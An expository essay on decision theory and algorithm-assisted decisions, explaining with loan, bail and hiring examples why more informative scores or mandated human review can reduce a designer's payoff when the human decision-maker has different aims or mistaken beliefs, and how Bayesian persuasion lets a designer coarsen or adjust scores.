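# When more information or mandated human review can reduce welfare under biased decision-makers

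## Why better information is normally expected to help

Many institutions use algorithms to make predictions about people. Banks predict whether a borrower will repay, courts predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals predict whether a patient has a disease. Often the algorithm only predicts, and a loan officer, judge or doctor makes the decision. Researchers in economics, computer science and law study how well these combinations of human and algorithm work.

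Two beliefs shape much of the policy in this area. The first is that a more accurate prediction can only improve a decision or leave it unchanged. The second is that people are safer when a human has to look at their case before anything happens to them. Twentieth-century mathematics supports both beliefs, and both are true under its assumptions. They can be false when an assumption fails, for instance because the human wants something different from the institution. Working through the argument on a small example is the easiest way to find the assumptions.

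### One loan application

A bank must approve or deny a loan, and nobody knows whether the applicant will repay or default. The bank's head office, which builds the prediction tool and sets the rules for its use, is the *designer*. The loan officer, who makes or signs off on the decision, is the *decision-maker*. The applicant is the *decision subject*. Economists call the designer the principal and the decision-maker the agent. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses these terms in its model of this kind of situation.

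Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 20, a default costs it 30, and a denial earns nothing. These payoffs come from an abstract example that *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) uses for another purpose. Half of all applicants would repay, so before the officer knows anything about a particular applicant, she should put the chance of repayment at 0.5. This is her *prior*. When she gets evidence, she revises the prior using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and the result is her *posterior*.

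If she puts the probability of repayment at p, approving is worth 20p − 30(1 − p) on average, or 50p − 30. This is positive when p is above 0.6 and negative when p is below it, so 0.6 is the *action threshold*, the probability at which she switches from denying to approving. At the prior of 0.5, approving would lose 5 on average, so she denies.

The same derivation works for any payoffs. If G is the gain from approving someone who repays and L the loss from approving someone who defaults, both measured against denial, the threshold is L/(L + G), or equivalently 1/(1 + G/L), so only the ratio of the two stakes matters. Doctors have long used this reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical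 Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). A very beneficial treatment with mild side effects is therefore worth giving even when the disease is unlikely.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to the choice between keeping a donated kidney in the standard allocation sequence and routing it outside. Wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence has a loss of 1 and wrongly moving it out has a loss of 0.5, so the threshold for keeping it in is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

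Real lenders' stakes vary between customers instead of staying at 20 and 30, so the threshold varies too. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) sets the cost of lending to a defaulter at the credit line times the share of it that the lender loses on default. A credit line of 40 with three quarters lost would give the 30 used here. The cost of rejecting a good customer is the forgone profit, adjusted for what the lender can expect to make or lose by lending to somebody else instead.

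### When one tool is more informative than another

Now head office builds a scoring tool with two outputs, "good" and "poor". It gives the right output for 80% of the applicants who would repay and for 80% of those who would default. Out of 100 applicants, 40 of the 50 who would repay score "good", and so do 10 of the 50 who would default. The posterior probability of repayment is therefore 40/50, or 0.8, after a "good" score and 0.2 after a "poor" one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, compares these numbers with those for a weaker tool that is right 60% of the time and yields posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4.

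The 80% tool is better in the precise sense that anyone who has it can use it to reproduce the 60% tool. Flipping its output at random one time in three gives a result that is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. The reverse is impossible, because someone with only the 60% tool can't tell which outputs were flipped. One source of information is *more informative* than another, in the sense named after the statistician David Blackwell, if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

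Blackwell's theorem connects the noise condition with decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, started from a different definition, from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment beats another if every result a decision-maker can attain with the second is also attainable with the first. He showed that the noise condition always implies this one and that the two coincide when there are only two states of the world, such as repay and default, but he did not yet know whether they coincide in general. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the proof that they do for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the form most people now quote, that the noise condition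 holds exactly when every decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule, whatever her prior and losses, likes the first source at least as much as the second.

This standard is demanding, and in many pairs of tools neither is more informative than the other. The theorem applies only when one tool is more informative, which is different from being more accurate. Suppose one tool flags half of the applicants who would repay and never flags a defaulter, while another flags half of the future defaulters and never flags anyone who would repay. Read as yes-or-no predictions, both are right 75% of the time. The first yields posterior probabilities of repayment of 1 and 1/3, and the second yields 0 and 2/3. Xu gives a quick test for tools with two outputs, in which the more informative tool is the one whose pair of posteriors encloses the other pair. Here neither pair encloses the other, so the better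 tool for a bank depends on how much it gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 30, the first tool is worth 5 per application and the second 2.5. With a gain of 40 and a loss of 10, a bank without a tool would approve everyone and earn an average of 15. The first tool adds nothing to that, while the second raises it to 17.5.

### Why free information cannot hurt a rational person deciding for herself

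A decision-maker who is given the tool can ignore it and do whatever she would have done without it, so the best she can achieve cannot get worse.

A slightly longer argument also shows how large the gain is. The officer's best average payoff at probability p is the larger of 0 (deny) and 50p − 30 (approve). Plotted against p, it is zero up to 0.6 and then rises. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The best payoff is convex in every decision problem because it is always the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, as Liang (2022) points out in proving Blackwell's theorem in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

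Posteriors must average out to the prior. Here, half of the applicants end up at 0.8 and half at 0.2, which averages to 0.5. With the evidence, the officer's expected payoff is therefore the average of the payoffs at two points on the curve, one on either side of the prior, and that average lies on the straight line between them. Her best payoff is 10 at 0.8 and 0 at 0.2, so she averages 5 with the tool. Without it, her belief stays at 0.5 and her payoff is 0.

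| Tool | Posterior after "good" | Posterior after "poor" | Best average payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The payoff never falls from one row of the table to the next, but it sometimes stays the same. The 60% tool changes what the officer believes, but no other action becomes better than denial. Liang gives another example, in which someone must guess which of two equally likely states holds and gets a reading that is right three times in four. A second, independent reading of the same quality doesn't help her, because it either supports the guess she would already make or makes the two states equally likely again, so that switching gains her nothing.

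Philosophers know the general result as Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), a note published long after Ramsey's death, already contains a proof using the convex curve. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains Good's own proof with an analogy to tax policy that also applies to loans. If a lender sorts applications into a "good" pile and a "poor" pile, choosing the best policy for each pile cannot do worse than imposing one policy on both, because the single policy is still available for each pile.

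The theorem's result holds only on average. With the 80% tool, one approved applicant in five defaults, and the bank would have done better on those loans without the tool. The theorem also covers only the decider's payoff, not how the applicant fares.

### What the argument assumes

Good's theorem is about one person who sees the information, makes the decision and bears the consequences. A bank splits these roles, so the first premise is that *the person who sees the information shares the aims by which we judge the results*. Suppose a default damages the officer's career, so she counts it as a loss of 60 while head office counts it as 30. Her threshold is then 60/80, or 0.75. For an applicant at 0.7, head office wants an approval and the officer wants a denial. Xu calls the range between the two thresholds, here 0.6 to 0.75, the *disagreement interval*. The officer can still ignore the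 score, but this protects only her own payoff, because she will use the score whenever it serves her aims, whether or not it serves the bank's.

The second premise is that *she updates correctly*. If the evidence supports 0.55 but she concludes 0.65, she approves a loan that loses 2.5 on average. Without the evidence, she would have denied it.

The third is that *the information leaves her incentives as they were*. Ahmed and Salow explain that Good's argument requires looking to be free of every cost, including time and lost opportunities, and not to affect any event on which the success of an action depends. A score on file can easily break this condition. If an officer approves a "poor" applicant who then defaults, she may have to explain a decision that she wouldn't have had to explain without the score. Her payoffs have changed along with her information, so a comparison along a single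 fixed curve no longer applies.

### Four ways to divide the work

The officer usually knows things that the algorithm does not. For example, she may have met the applicant and heard about a new job. This *private information* is the main reason to keep her involved. Suppose her judgment from the interview is also right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the algorithm's.

When the officer decides alone, she relies on the interview and earns the bank 5 per application. The bank also earns 5 per application under automation, where the algorithm decides without her.

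In the third arrangement, a human receives a *prediction*, which gives the probability of an outcome but leaves the decision to her. The officer combines the score with her interview and approves an applicant only when both are favourable, because one good sign and one bad sign return her estimate to 0.5. Out of 100 applicants, she approves 32 who repay and 2 who default. The average rises to 5.8.

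In the fourth case, the algorithm issues a *recommendation* on what to do, and a rule requires a human to make or approve every decision, whatever the algorithm's output. This is *mandated review*. Xu treats the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as a rule of this type. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*. In the example, the officer overrides 16 approvals in every 100 applications. Half of those applicants would have repaid, so half of her overrides look like mistakes afterwards. The bank still comes out 80 ahead over the 100 applications, and the average is again 5.8.

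The case for human review rests on the same theorem. The score and the interview together are more informative than either alone, so if an officer meets all three premises, adding her review to the algorithm can only improve decisions, and so can giving her the algorithm's score. If she fails to meet any of the premises, neither improvement is guaranteed.

Some systems combine automatic decisions with human review. Xu describes the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. Reports above certain scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides on the rest after seeing the score and other information.

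### Worse than none, and worse than less

Information can do harm compared with having none or compared with having less. Suppose the officer earns the bank 5 per application unaided and 3 when she sees detailed scores. The scores are then *worse than none*, and the bank would gain by switching the tool off. Suppose instead that she earns 5 unaided, 7 when she sees only "good" or "poor", and 6 with detailed scores. The detailed scores are then *worse than less*. They are better than no tool, but the bank would earn more if she saw only "good" or "poor".

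Neither harm can happen to a decision-maker who meets the premises. Whitmeyer shows that a person who reacts too weakly to evidence can be immune to the first harm and still suffer the second. A trial that compares a tool only with no tool would miss the second harm.

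## What counts as bias, and whose welfare falls

A loan officer who rejects an applicant the bank would have approved may want something different from the bank, or she may be wrong about the applicant's chances of repaying. Researchers call both bias. Better evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but an officer with different aims will use it to pursue those aims.

Among applicants about whom the officer has the same evidence, including anything only she knows, let p be the share who would repay and q the probability of repayment she assigns to each. The bank wants an approval when p is above its threshold, and the officer approves when q is above hers. She has a *preference bias* if q equals p but her threshold differs from the bank's. She has a *belief bias* if the thresholds are equal but q is predictably too high or too low for some recognisable kind of applicant. A person can have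 both biases.

A belief bias can arise without bad reasoning. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) describe an employer who correctly estimates a group's average productivity but doesn't know that its more productive members are the ones who apply. She will underrate those applicants even if she interprets all other evidence perfectly.

### Noise, lack of skill and disagreement

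People also decide differently from an algorithm for reasons other than bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, treats a judge's prediction as the product of three inputs. These are recorded facts such as age and criminal history, facts unavailable to the algorithm, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as the effects of fatigue. Noise raises some estimates and lowers others. It still reduces welfare because it puts some estimates on the wrong side of the threshold.

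The review describes evidence of noise from Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York bail decisions. They trained a model to imitate the judges, and in simulations its decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own. The model plausibly did better because it kept the judges' usual way of weighing a case, including its biases, but dropped the variation from one case to the next.

An unskilled decision-maker has weak private information, which is not a bias if she knows how weak it is. The bank in the earlier example gains 20 from a repaid loan and loses 30 on a default, and its scoring tool is right 80% of the time. Suppose a new officer's interviews are right only 60% of the time. If she knows this, a bad interview after a "good" score lowers her estimate of the chance of repayment from 0.8 to 0.73. She still approves the loan, and the bank earns 5 per application, the same as with the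 tool alone. If she thinks her interviews are right 80% of the time, the same bad interview lowers her estimate to 0.5. She rejects the applicant, and the bank's average falls to 3.6. This is overconfidence, a belief bias about the quality of one's own evidence.

Disagreement is harder to separate from bias. Jailing more defendants prevents some crimes but also locks up more people who would not have committed any. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that strict and lenient judges may simply disagree about which of these errors is worse, and that choosing a threshold is a normative matter. Such a disagreement looks exactly like a preference bias. The two differ in whether someone else had the authority to set the threshold. If a statute leaves the choice to the judge, she has no official threshold to depart from.

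But not all differences between judges are of this kind. If strict judges differed only in having a lower threshold for detention, the extra people they jail would be the next most dangerous. In the New York data, the extra detainees instead came from the whole range of predicted risk.

### Where the familiar cases belong

Risk aversion is a preference bias when the designer is not equally risk-averse. Xu gives the example of bank managers who are more cautious about risky opportunities than a profit-maximising algorithm would be. A preference for inaction is similar. If the officer would give up 5 to avoid the trouble of approving a loan, she approves only when 50p − 30 exceeds 5, so her threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Xu's example is a social worker who investigates too few reports because investigating is a burden to him.

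Xu also lists doctors who give too much weight to striking but uninformative signs. Xu's model doesn't strictly cover this belief bias, because its agent updates correctly and differs from the principal only in payoffs. For the same reason, it doesn't strictly cover several other belief biases that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list from experiments with judges and jurors, such as neglecting base rates and judging past decisions with hindsight.

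Economists usually divide discrimination into taste-based and statistical discrimination. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) defines the taste-based kind as treating a qualified person worse as a matter of taste alone. This is a preference bias, in which the decision-maker applies a stricter threshold to one group. In statistical discrimination, she uses group membership as evidence about something she cannot observe, such as productivity. If her beliefs about the groups are accurate and she shares the designer's threshold, she has neither bias as defined here. She then serves the designer's aims as well as her evidence allows, but her decisions may still be unjust or illegal.

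Bohren and colleagues add inaccurate statistical discrimination, where beliefs about the groups are wrong. They trace many such beliefs to stereotypes that exaggerate real differences. For example, someone may conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model such a person, who wants only to make accurate estimates but starts out believing that two groups differ more than they do.

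### Two hard cases

American law commonly treats youth as a reason for leniency, on the grounds that young people are less to blame for what they do. But youth also predicts reoffending. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in the widely used COMPAS violent recidivism score. A judge who often departs from the score in favour of 19-year-olds will therefore seem to be ignoring the best evidence available, even though the score measures only risk and a sentence has other purposes besides reducing it.

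The judge's leniency could have several explanations. If the law requires her to weigh blame as well as risk, she may be doing her job, and the score leaves out part of what she is supposed to consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. If the law limits her to risk, as it does in some bail decisions, the same leniency is a preference bias. It is a belief bias if she thinks that young people rarely reoffend. And if she has learned something reassuring about this particular defendant, she may not be biased.

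Stevenson and Slobogin worry more about the opposite mistake. A "high risk" label suggests bad character, so even when the score is accurate, a judge who doesn't know that it mostly reflects age may in effect treat the defendant as more blameworthy for being young.

In the other case, a loan officer requires 70% confidence that an applicant will repay, while the bank requires only 50%. Suppose this bank gains 30 from a repaid loan and loses 30 on a default. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is worth 6 to the bank on average, but the officer turns him down. The obvious explanation is that the officer has a preference bias.

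But suppose her estimates run 20 percentage points too high. When she feels 70% sure, the true figure is 50%, so she makes the decisions the bank wants. She has no bias if she knows about the error and allows for it, but two biases that cancel out if she has never noticed it. In the second case, a tool that corrected her estimates would remove only one of the biases, and she would start rejecting everyone whose true figure is between 50% and 70%.

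### Why choices rarely reveal which bias is at work

An outsider who sees only approvals and rejections cannot tell a high threshold from a pessimistic belief. Bohren and colleagues show this with a hiring model. An employer estimates an applicant's productivity as a weighted average of the applicant's test score and what she believes is the average for the applicant's group. In their example, the score has a weight of 0.8 and the group average 0.2, and she hires anyone whose estimated productivity is at least 6. If she believes a group averages 5, its members need a score of at least (6 − 0.2 × 5)/0.8, or 6.25.

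Now suppose she demands a score of 6.75 from a second group. She may believe that this group also averages 5 but dislike its members and require an estimated productivity of 6.4 from them. Or she may apply the same standard of 6 to everyone and believe that the second group averages only 3. She would make the same decision about every applicant in either case, and also under many mixtures of dislike and pessimism.

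Data on how the workers actually perform are not enough to tell whether the employer is prejudiced or has mistaken beliefs about the group. Suppose the second group's true average is 4.5. Researchers who assume that the employer knows this will calculate that she requires 6.3 from its members and conclude that she is prejudiced. But if she believes that the average is 3, she has no prejudice, only a mistaken belief. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals and found that only 6.7% tested for inaccurate beliefs.

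One way to separate the two is to give the employer more evidence of the same kind, such as several test scores instead of one. Her belief about the group then matters less and less, while her dislike matters as much as before. The model's formula gives these results for the two employers:

| Number of test scores | Extra points demanded by the employer who dislikes the group | Extra points demanded by the pessimistic employer |
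|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The extra evidence has to be of the same type. Adding a school record to a test score doesn't work, because the employer may think school records are more reliable for one group than for the other.

Another way is to ask people what they believe. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers made wage offers to people who had answered a set of questions. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. They also predicted that the Americans would do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap, which the usual reasoning would have attributed to a taste for Indian workers. When the researchers told the employers the true averages, they moved their later offers in the direction of the correction, which they would have had little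 reason to do if the false belief had been a cover for dislike.

Private information makes the problem worse, because a judge who departs from an algorithm may have information that the algorithm lacks. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of choices can be justified by some combination of preferences and private information. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so those outcomes are also missing.

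Rambachan gets around this by combining an assumption with the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. The assumption specifies which characteristics judges may care about for their own sake. For example, a judge might treat defendants differently because of race, but care about past missed court dates only because they predict future ones. Because some judges release more people than others, the random assignment puts limits on how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released. If, among defendants of the same race, a judge releases one type who miss court more often than the upper limit for another type she jails, no threshold or private information can justify her choices. At least 20% of the New York City judges in the 2008–2013 data made such mistakes, reacting too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

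The result depends on what judges are assumed to care about. Someone who thinks judges may properly favour the young would have to compare defendants of the same age, and could no longer count leniency to the young as a mistake.

### Four measures of welfare

Whether a tool does harm also depends on what we measure. *Accuracy* is the share of decisions that are correct, and it counts false positives and false negatives equally. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. The *designer's payoff* weights each kind of error by how much it harms the designer. The *subject's payoff* is what the defendant, patient or applicant gains or loses from the decision. *Social welfare* combines the payoffs of everyone affected, using weights that someone has to choose.

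The bank's payoff and the applicants' payoff can move in different directions. In the bank example, suppose the bank gains 30 on each loan that is repaid and loses 30 on each that is not, and that 60 of every 100 applicants would repay. Each applicant values an approval at 20, whether or not he would repay. Without a tool, the bank approves everyone. With a tool, it approves those who score "good". The last column adds the two payoffs with equal weights.

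| Tool | Accuracy | Approvals per 100 | Bank's payoff per application | Applicant's average payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 56 | 12 | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| Always right | 100% | 60 | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The 80% tool doubles the bank's payoff and nearly halves the applicants'. As a group, applicants do better with the perfect tool than with the 80% tool, but best with no tool. Those who would repay are certain to be approved with either no tool or the perfect tool, but have only an 80% chance with the 80% tool. Those who would default do worse with the 80% tool than with no tool, and worse still with the perfect tool.

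In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) set a person's payoff from a correct decision at zero and ask what he gains or loses from each kind of error. Accuracy helps him if both errors hurt him equally, as they might hurt a patient who needs the right diagnosis. It harms him if he benefits equally from both errors because he wants to hide what he did. The loan applicant gains 20 from a mistaken approval and loses 20 from a mistaken rejection, so whether a more accurate tool helps him depends on which errors it removes. Patty and Penn conclude that statistical measures of fairness, many of which rest on accuracy, have no general connection with the welfare of the people being judged.

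The applicant's preferences also matter. If defaulting would leave him worse off than being rejected, wrongly approving him hurts him just as wrongly rejecting him does, and a more accurate tool may protect him from a loan he can't repay.

Most models in this literature measure the designer's payoff, even when the papers refer to decision subjects. Xu writes that mandatory human involvement can worsen decision quality "for some decision subjects", but the propositions behind this claim compare the principal's payoffs. The phrase therefore refers to subjects in whose cases the principal does worse, and those defendants or applicants might do better. Gillis and colleagues measure accuracy and the gap between groups, neither of which is the subjects' own payoff.

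In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) explicitly define a social welfare function that can give more weight to outcomes for a disadvantaged group. They keep it separate from the aims of the firms that build and use the algorithms, and they criticise earlier research for assuming that the designer shares society's preferences.

### Whose aims set the standard?

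Calling a departure from the designer's threshold "preference bias" seems to assume that the designer is right. In the model by Rambachan and colleagues, some firms that build algorithms are prejudiced. A human reviewer who resisted such a firm's algorithm would be biased under this definition, even though she would be reducing discrimination.

The objection is correct about the word "bias", and the loan officer who demands a 70% chance of repayment shows why the definition matters. Suppose a borrower gains 6 from a loan that he repays and loses 54 if he defaults, while the bank gains 30 or loses 30. The total gain is then 36 and the total loss is 84, so the threshold that maximises their combined welfare is 84/120, or 0.7. The officer's threshold is therefore the best one for the bank and the borrower together, and the bank's own threshold of 0.5 is too low.

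One reply is to use "preference bias" only to describe a difference between two parties' preferences, without implying that either is at fault. The mathematics is the same whichever party is right. A model can show that a better score lowers the bank's payoff when the officer's threshold is higher than the bank's, but whether we should mind is a separate question. This seems right, but it means that a result about "worse decisions" has no policy implication until someone has defended the designer's aims.

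Those aims sometimes have a claim to authority that the decision-maker's own aims lack. When a legislature has specified which considerations count in a bail hearing, a judge who adds her own overrides a public decision. A bank's profit target has no such public authority, although the officer may still have a duty to her employer.

The objection is much weaker against belief bias. An officer who wrongly thinks an applicant will default may fail by her own standards as well as the bank's. Rambachan's test relies on this, since it looks for choices that no permitted set of preferences could justify.

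One can also look for conclusions that hold under many different aims. Rambachan measures social welfare as a weighted average of the share of released defendants who miss court and the share of defendants who are jailed, and then varies the weights. For judges who make systematic mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occur, never lowered welfare, and it raised welfare by up to 20% under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes. Letting the algorithm decide every case raised welfare under some weights and lowered it by up to 25% under others, so anyone who wants to replace judges entirely has to defend a view about how bad it is to jail someone before trial.

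## Different aims: how a better prediction can lead to worse decisions

In this section, the bank's loan officer reads every score correctly, knows nothing else about the applicant, and has to decide every case herself. Of the three premises behind the value of information, only shared aims fails, because her aims differ from the bank's. That alone can make a better prediction lead to worse decisions, judged by the bank's aims. The next section covers what changes when she has private information or the bank can automate decisions.

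### A tool that lowers accuracy

As in the earlier case of the officer who is stricter than her bank, the bank's threshold is 0.5 and the officer's is 0.7. The bank gains 30 from a repaid loan and loses 30 on a default, so its payoff rises with the share of right decisions. The officer also counts a repaid loan as a gain of 30, but she counts a default as a loss of 70. Three quarters of applicants would repay.

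Without a tool, she puts every applicant at 0.75 and approves them all. She is right 75% of the time.

Now the bank gives her a tool that sorts applicants into two equal groups, one with a 0.6 chance of repaying and the other with a 0.9 chance. She approves the second group, correctly in 90% of cases, and denies the first, correctly in only 40%, so the tool lowers her overall accuracy to 65%. Out of 100 applicants, she now turns away 50, of whom 20 would have defaulted and 30 would have repaid.

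A stronger tool assigns a quarter of applicants a 0.3 probability of repaying and the rest a 0.9 probability. The officer denies the first group, as the bank would, and approves the rest. 70% of her denials and 90% of her approvals are correct, so her accuracy rises to 85%.

| Tool | Applicants approved | Right decisions | Officer's own payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 5 |
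| Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 | 50% | 65% | 10 |
| Scores of 0.3 and 0.9 | 75% | 85% | 15 |

The second tool is more informative than the first in Blackwell's sense, because anyone who has it can reproduce the first by picking a third of the 0.9 group at random and adding them to the 0.3 group. The last column rises from row to row, as Good's theorem implies for the person who decides.

### Why middling tools do the most harm

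Keep the upper score at 0.9 and let the lower score fall from 0.7 to 0. Each tool in this series is more informative than the one before it. (The officer approves when she is exactly at her threshold.)

| Lower score | Share of applicants who get it | Officer's decision on them | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 75% | Approve | 75% |
| 0.69 | 71% | Deny | 48% |
| 0.60 | 50% | Deny | 65% |
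| 0.50 | 37.5% | Deny | 75% |
| 0.30 | 25% | Deny | 85% |
| 0 | 17% | Deny | 92% |

A very weak tool does no harm because it changes no decisions. Harm begins abruptly when the lower score drops just below 0.7, because the officer then denies a large group of people, most of whom would have repaid. As the score falls further, the group shrinks and each denial is less likely to be a mistake. At 0.5 the tool breaks even, and below that the bank agrees with the denials. Tools of intermediate strength are therefore the harmful ones, because their lower score falls inside the disagreement interval, where the officer denies loans the bank would approve.

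The convex curve from the first section shows what has gone wrong. At any probability p, approving is right with probability p and denying with probability 1 − p. The bank would always choose the higher of these two lines, but the officer decides, and between 0.5 and 0.7 she chooses the lower one. The curve of the bank's results dips in that range and is no longer convex. With scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the bank gets the average of 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.65, less than the 0.75 it had at the prior.

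A tool that lowers accuracy with one officer can raise it with a more biased one. Xu proves that the principal never does better by delegating to an agent with a wider disagreement interval than to one with a narrower interval, but that result concerns the level of the payoff, not how much a tool changes it. Suppose the officer's threshold is 0.8. Without a tool she denies everyone and is right 25% of the time. The tool with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, which lowered accuracy by ten points when her threshold was 0.7, now raises it by forty points to 65%, because she approves the half of applicants who score 0.9. Whether a tool helps depends on what the officer would do without it as well as on how far her aims are from the bank's.

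A perfect tool is safe in the loan example because the bank and the officer agree about applicants who are certain to repay or certain to default. But people with different aims can disagree even when they know all the facts. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which the agent likes an outcome that the principal dislikes. The principal's payoff is about 0.71 if the agent learns nothing and averages zero if the agent learns everything.

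The harm also depends on the decision being all-or-nothing. Suppose the officer instead sets an interest rate, always one point above the rate the bank would choose on the same evidence, and the bank's loss is the square of the error. On average, that loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the ideal rate plus a constant 1 for the officer's bias. Better predictions reduce the uncertainty without changing the bias term, so they can't hurt the bank.

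### Withholding part of the score

The bank can stop showing the officer distinctions she reacts badly to. In a different hypothetical pool of applicants, 20% score 0.3, 30% score 0.6 and 50% score 0.9. If the officer sees every score, she approves only the top group, and 71% of her decisions are right.

Suppose the tool shows only "poor" for the 0.3 group and "good" for everyone else. Applicants rated "good" have an average repayment chance of 0.7875, which is above the officer's threshold, so she approves them all and accuracy rises to 77%. The bank could not do better by deciding for itself with the full scores, because it would also approve everyone at 0.6 and 0.9.

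In this pool, the detailed scores lead to worse decisions than the two categories, but much better decisions than no scores. Overall, 69% of these applicants would repay, so an officer with no tool would deny them all and be right 31% of the time. The officer herself earns 10 per application with full scores, 7 with the two categories and 0 with no tool. She would therefore prefer the full scores, but she still gains from using the two categories.

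### Bayesian persuasion

Economists call this kind of problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender chooses what a receiver will learn, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and then acts in her own interest. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

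The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The probability of guilt in this group is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts all 60.

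The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor has to report the result honestly, so nobody deceives her. But the investigation has no value to her because it doesn't make her right more often. When she acquitted everyone, she was right in 70 out of 100 cases. With the investigation, she is still right in 70, of which 40 are acquittals and 30 are convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can give a rational receiver any set of posteriors that average out to her prior. This gives a general way to find the best disclosure. We first graph the sender's payoff at each posterior, given what the receiver will do there. We then draw the lowest concave curve that never passes below the graph, like a string stretched over the top. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can get on average. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a posterior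 of 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, the conviction rate above.

Full disclosure is best for the sender if the sender's payoff curve is convex, and silence is best if it is concave. Silence can also be best when the receiver already does what the sender wants. Liang notes that the prosecutor gains nothing from any investigation when the prior probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The bank in the first loan example is in a similar position if its only tool is the one with scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The officer already approves everyone, as the bank would, so the bank should not share the tool with the officer.

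Unlike the prosecutor, a bank wants some applications denied, and it can't design any investigation it likes. It can only blur the scores its algorithm produces. The model allows for this limit if we treat the score itself as the unknown fact. The bank can then use the prosecutor's method of mixing cases until the receiver is just willing to act. Suppose 20% of applicants score 0.3, 60% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.9. Merging the top two groups now fails, because they average 0.675 and the officer denies them all. The bank does best by merging the 0.9 group with two thirds of the 0.6 group, chosen at random. This merged group averages exactly 0.7, so the officer approves it and denies the remaining third of the 0.6 group. Accuracy is 64%, compared with 56% under full disclosure, but the officer, like the judge, gains nothing from the tool.

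In the model, the sender must commit to a disclosure rule before seeing the case. If the prosecutor could invent results, he would always report guilt, and the judge would learn nothing. Hiding an unwelcome result would not help him if the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify what he reports, because she would treat his silence as a bad sign for his case. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that commit to coarse grades and agencies that commit to a procedure for rating hospitals. A bank can commit fairly easily by writing its categories into software, provided the officer believes that nobody adjusts them case by case.

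### Recommendations that offset a bias

A designer could also keep the score detailed but change its value. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study how far an algorithm can control a decision-maker, whom they call the judge, through recommendations alone. As in the loan examples, the judge has no private information. The decision is a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm knows both the ideal decision and how the judge reacts to every recommendation.

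One of their judges is a loan manager who underweights high probabilities. If he sees a probability n, he acts on √n/(√n + √(1 − n)). He therefore treats an applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying as having a 0.67 chance. The algorithm has to show him 0.94 for him to act on the true 0.8. Another judge is more lenient towards women. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman, the algorithm has to recommend 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman.

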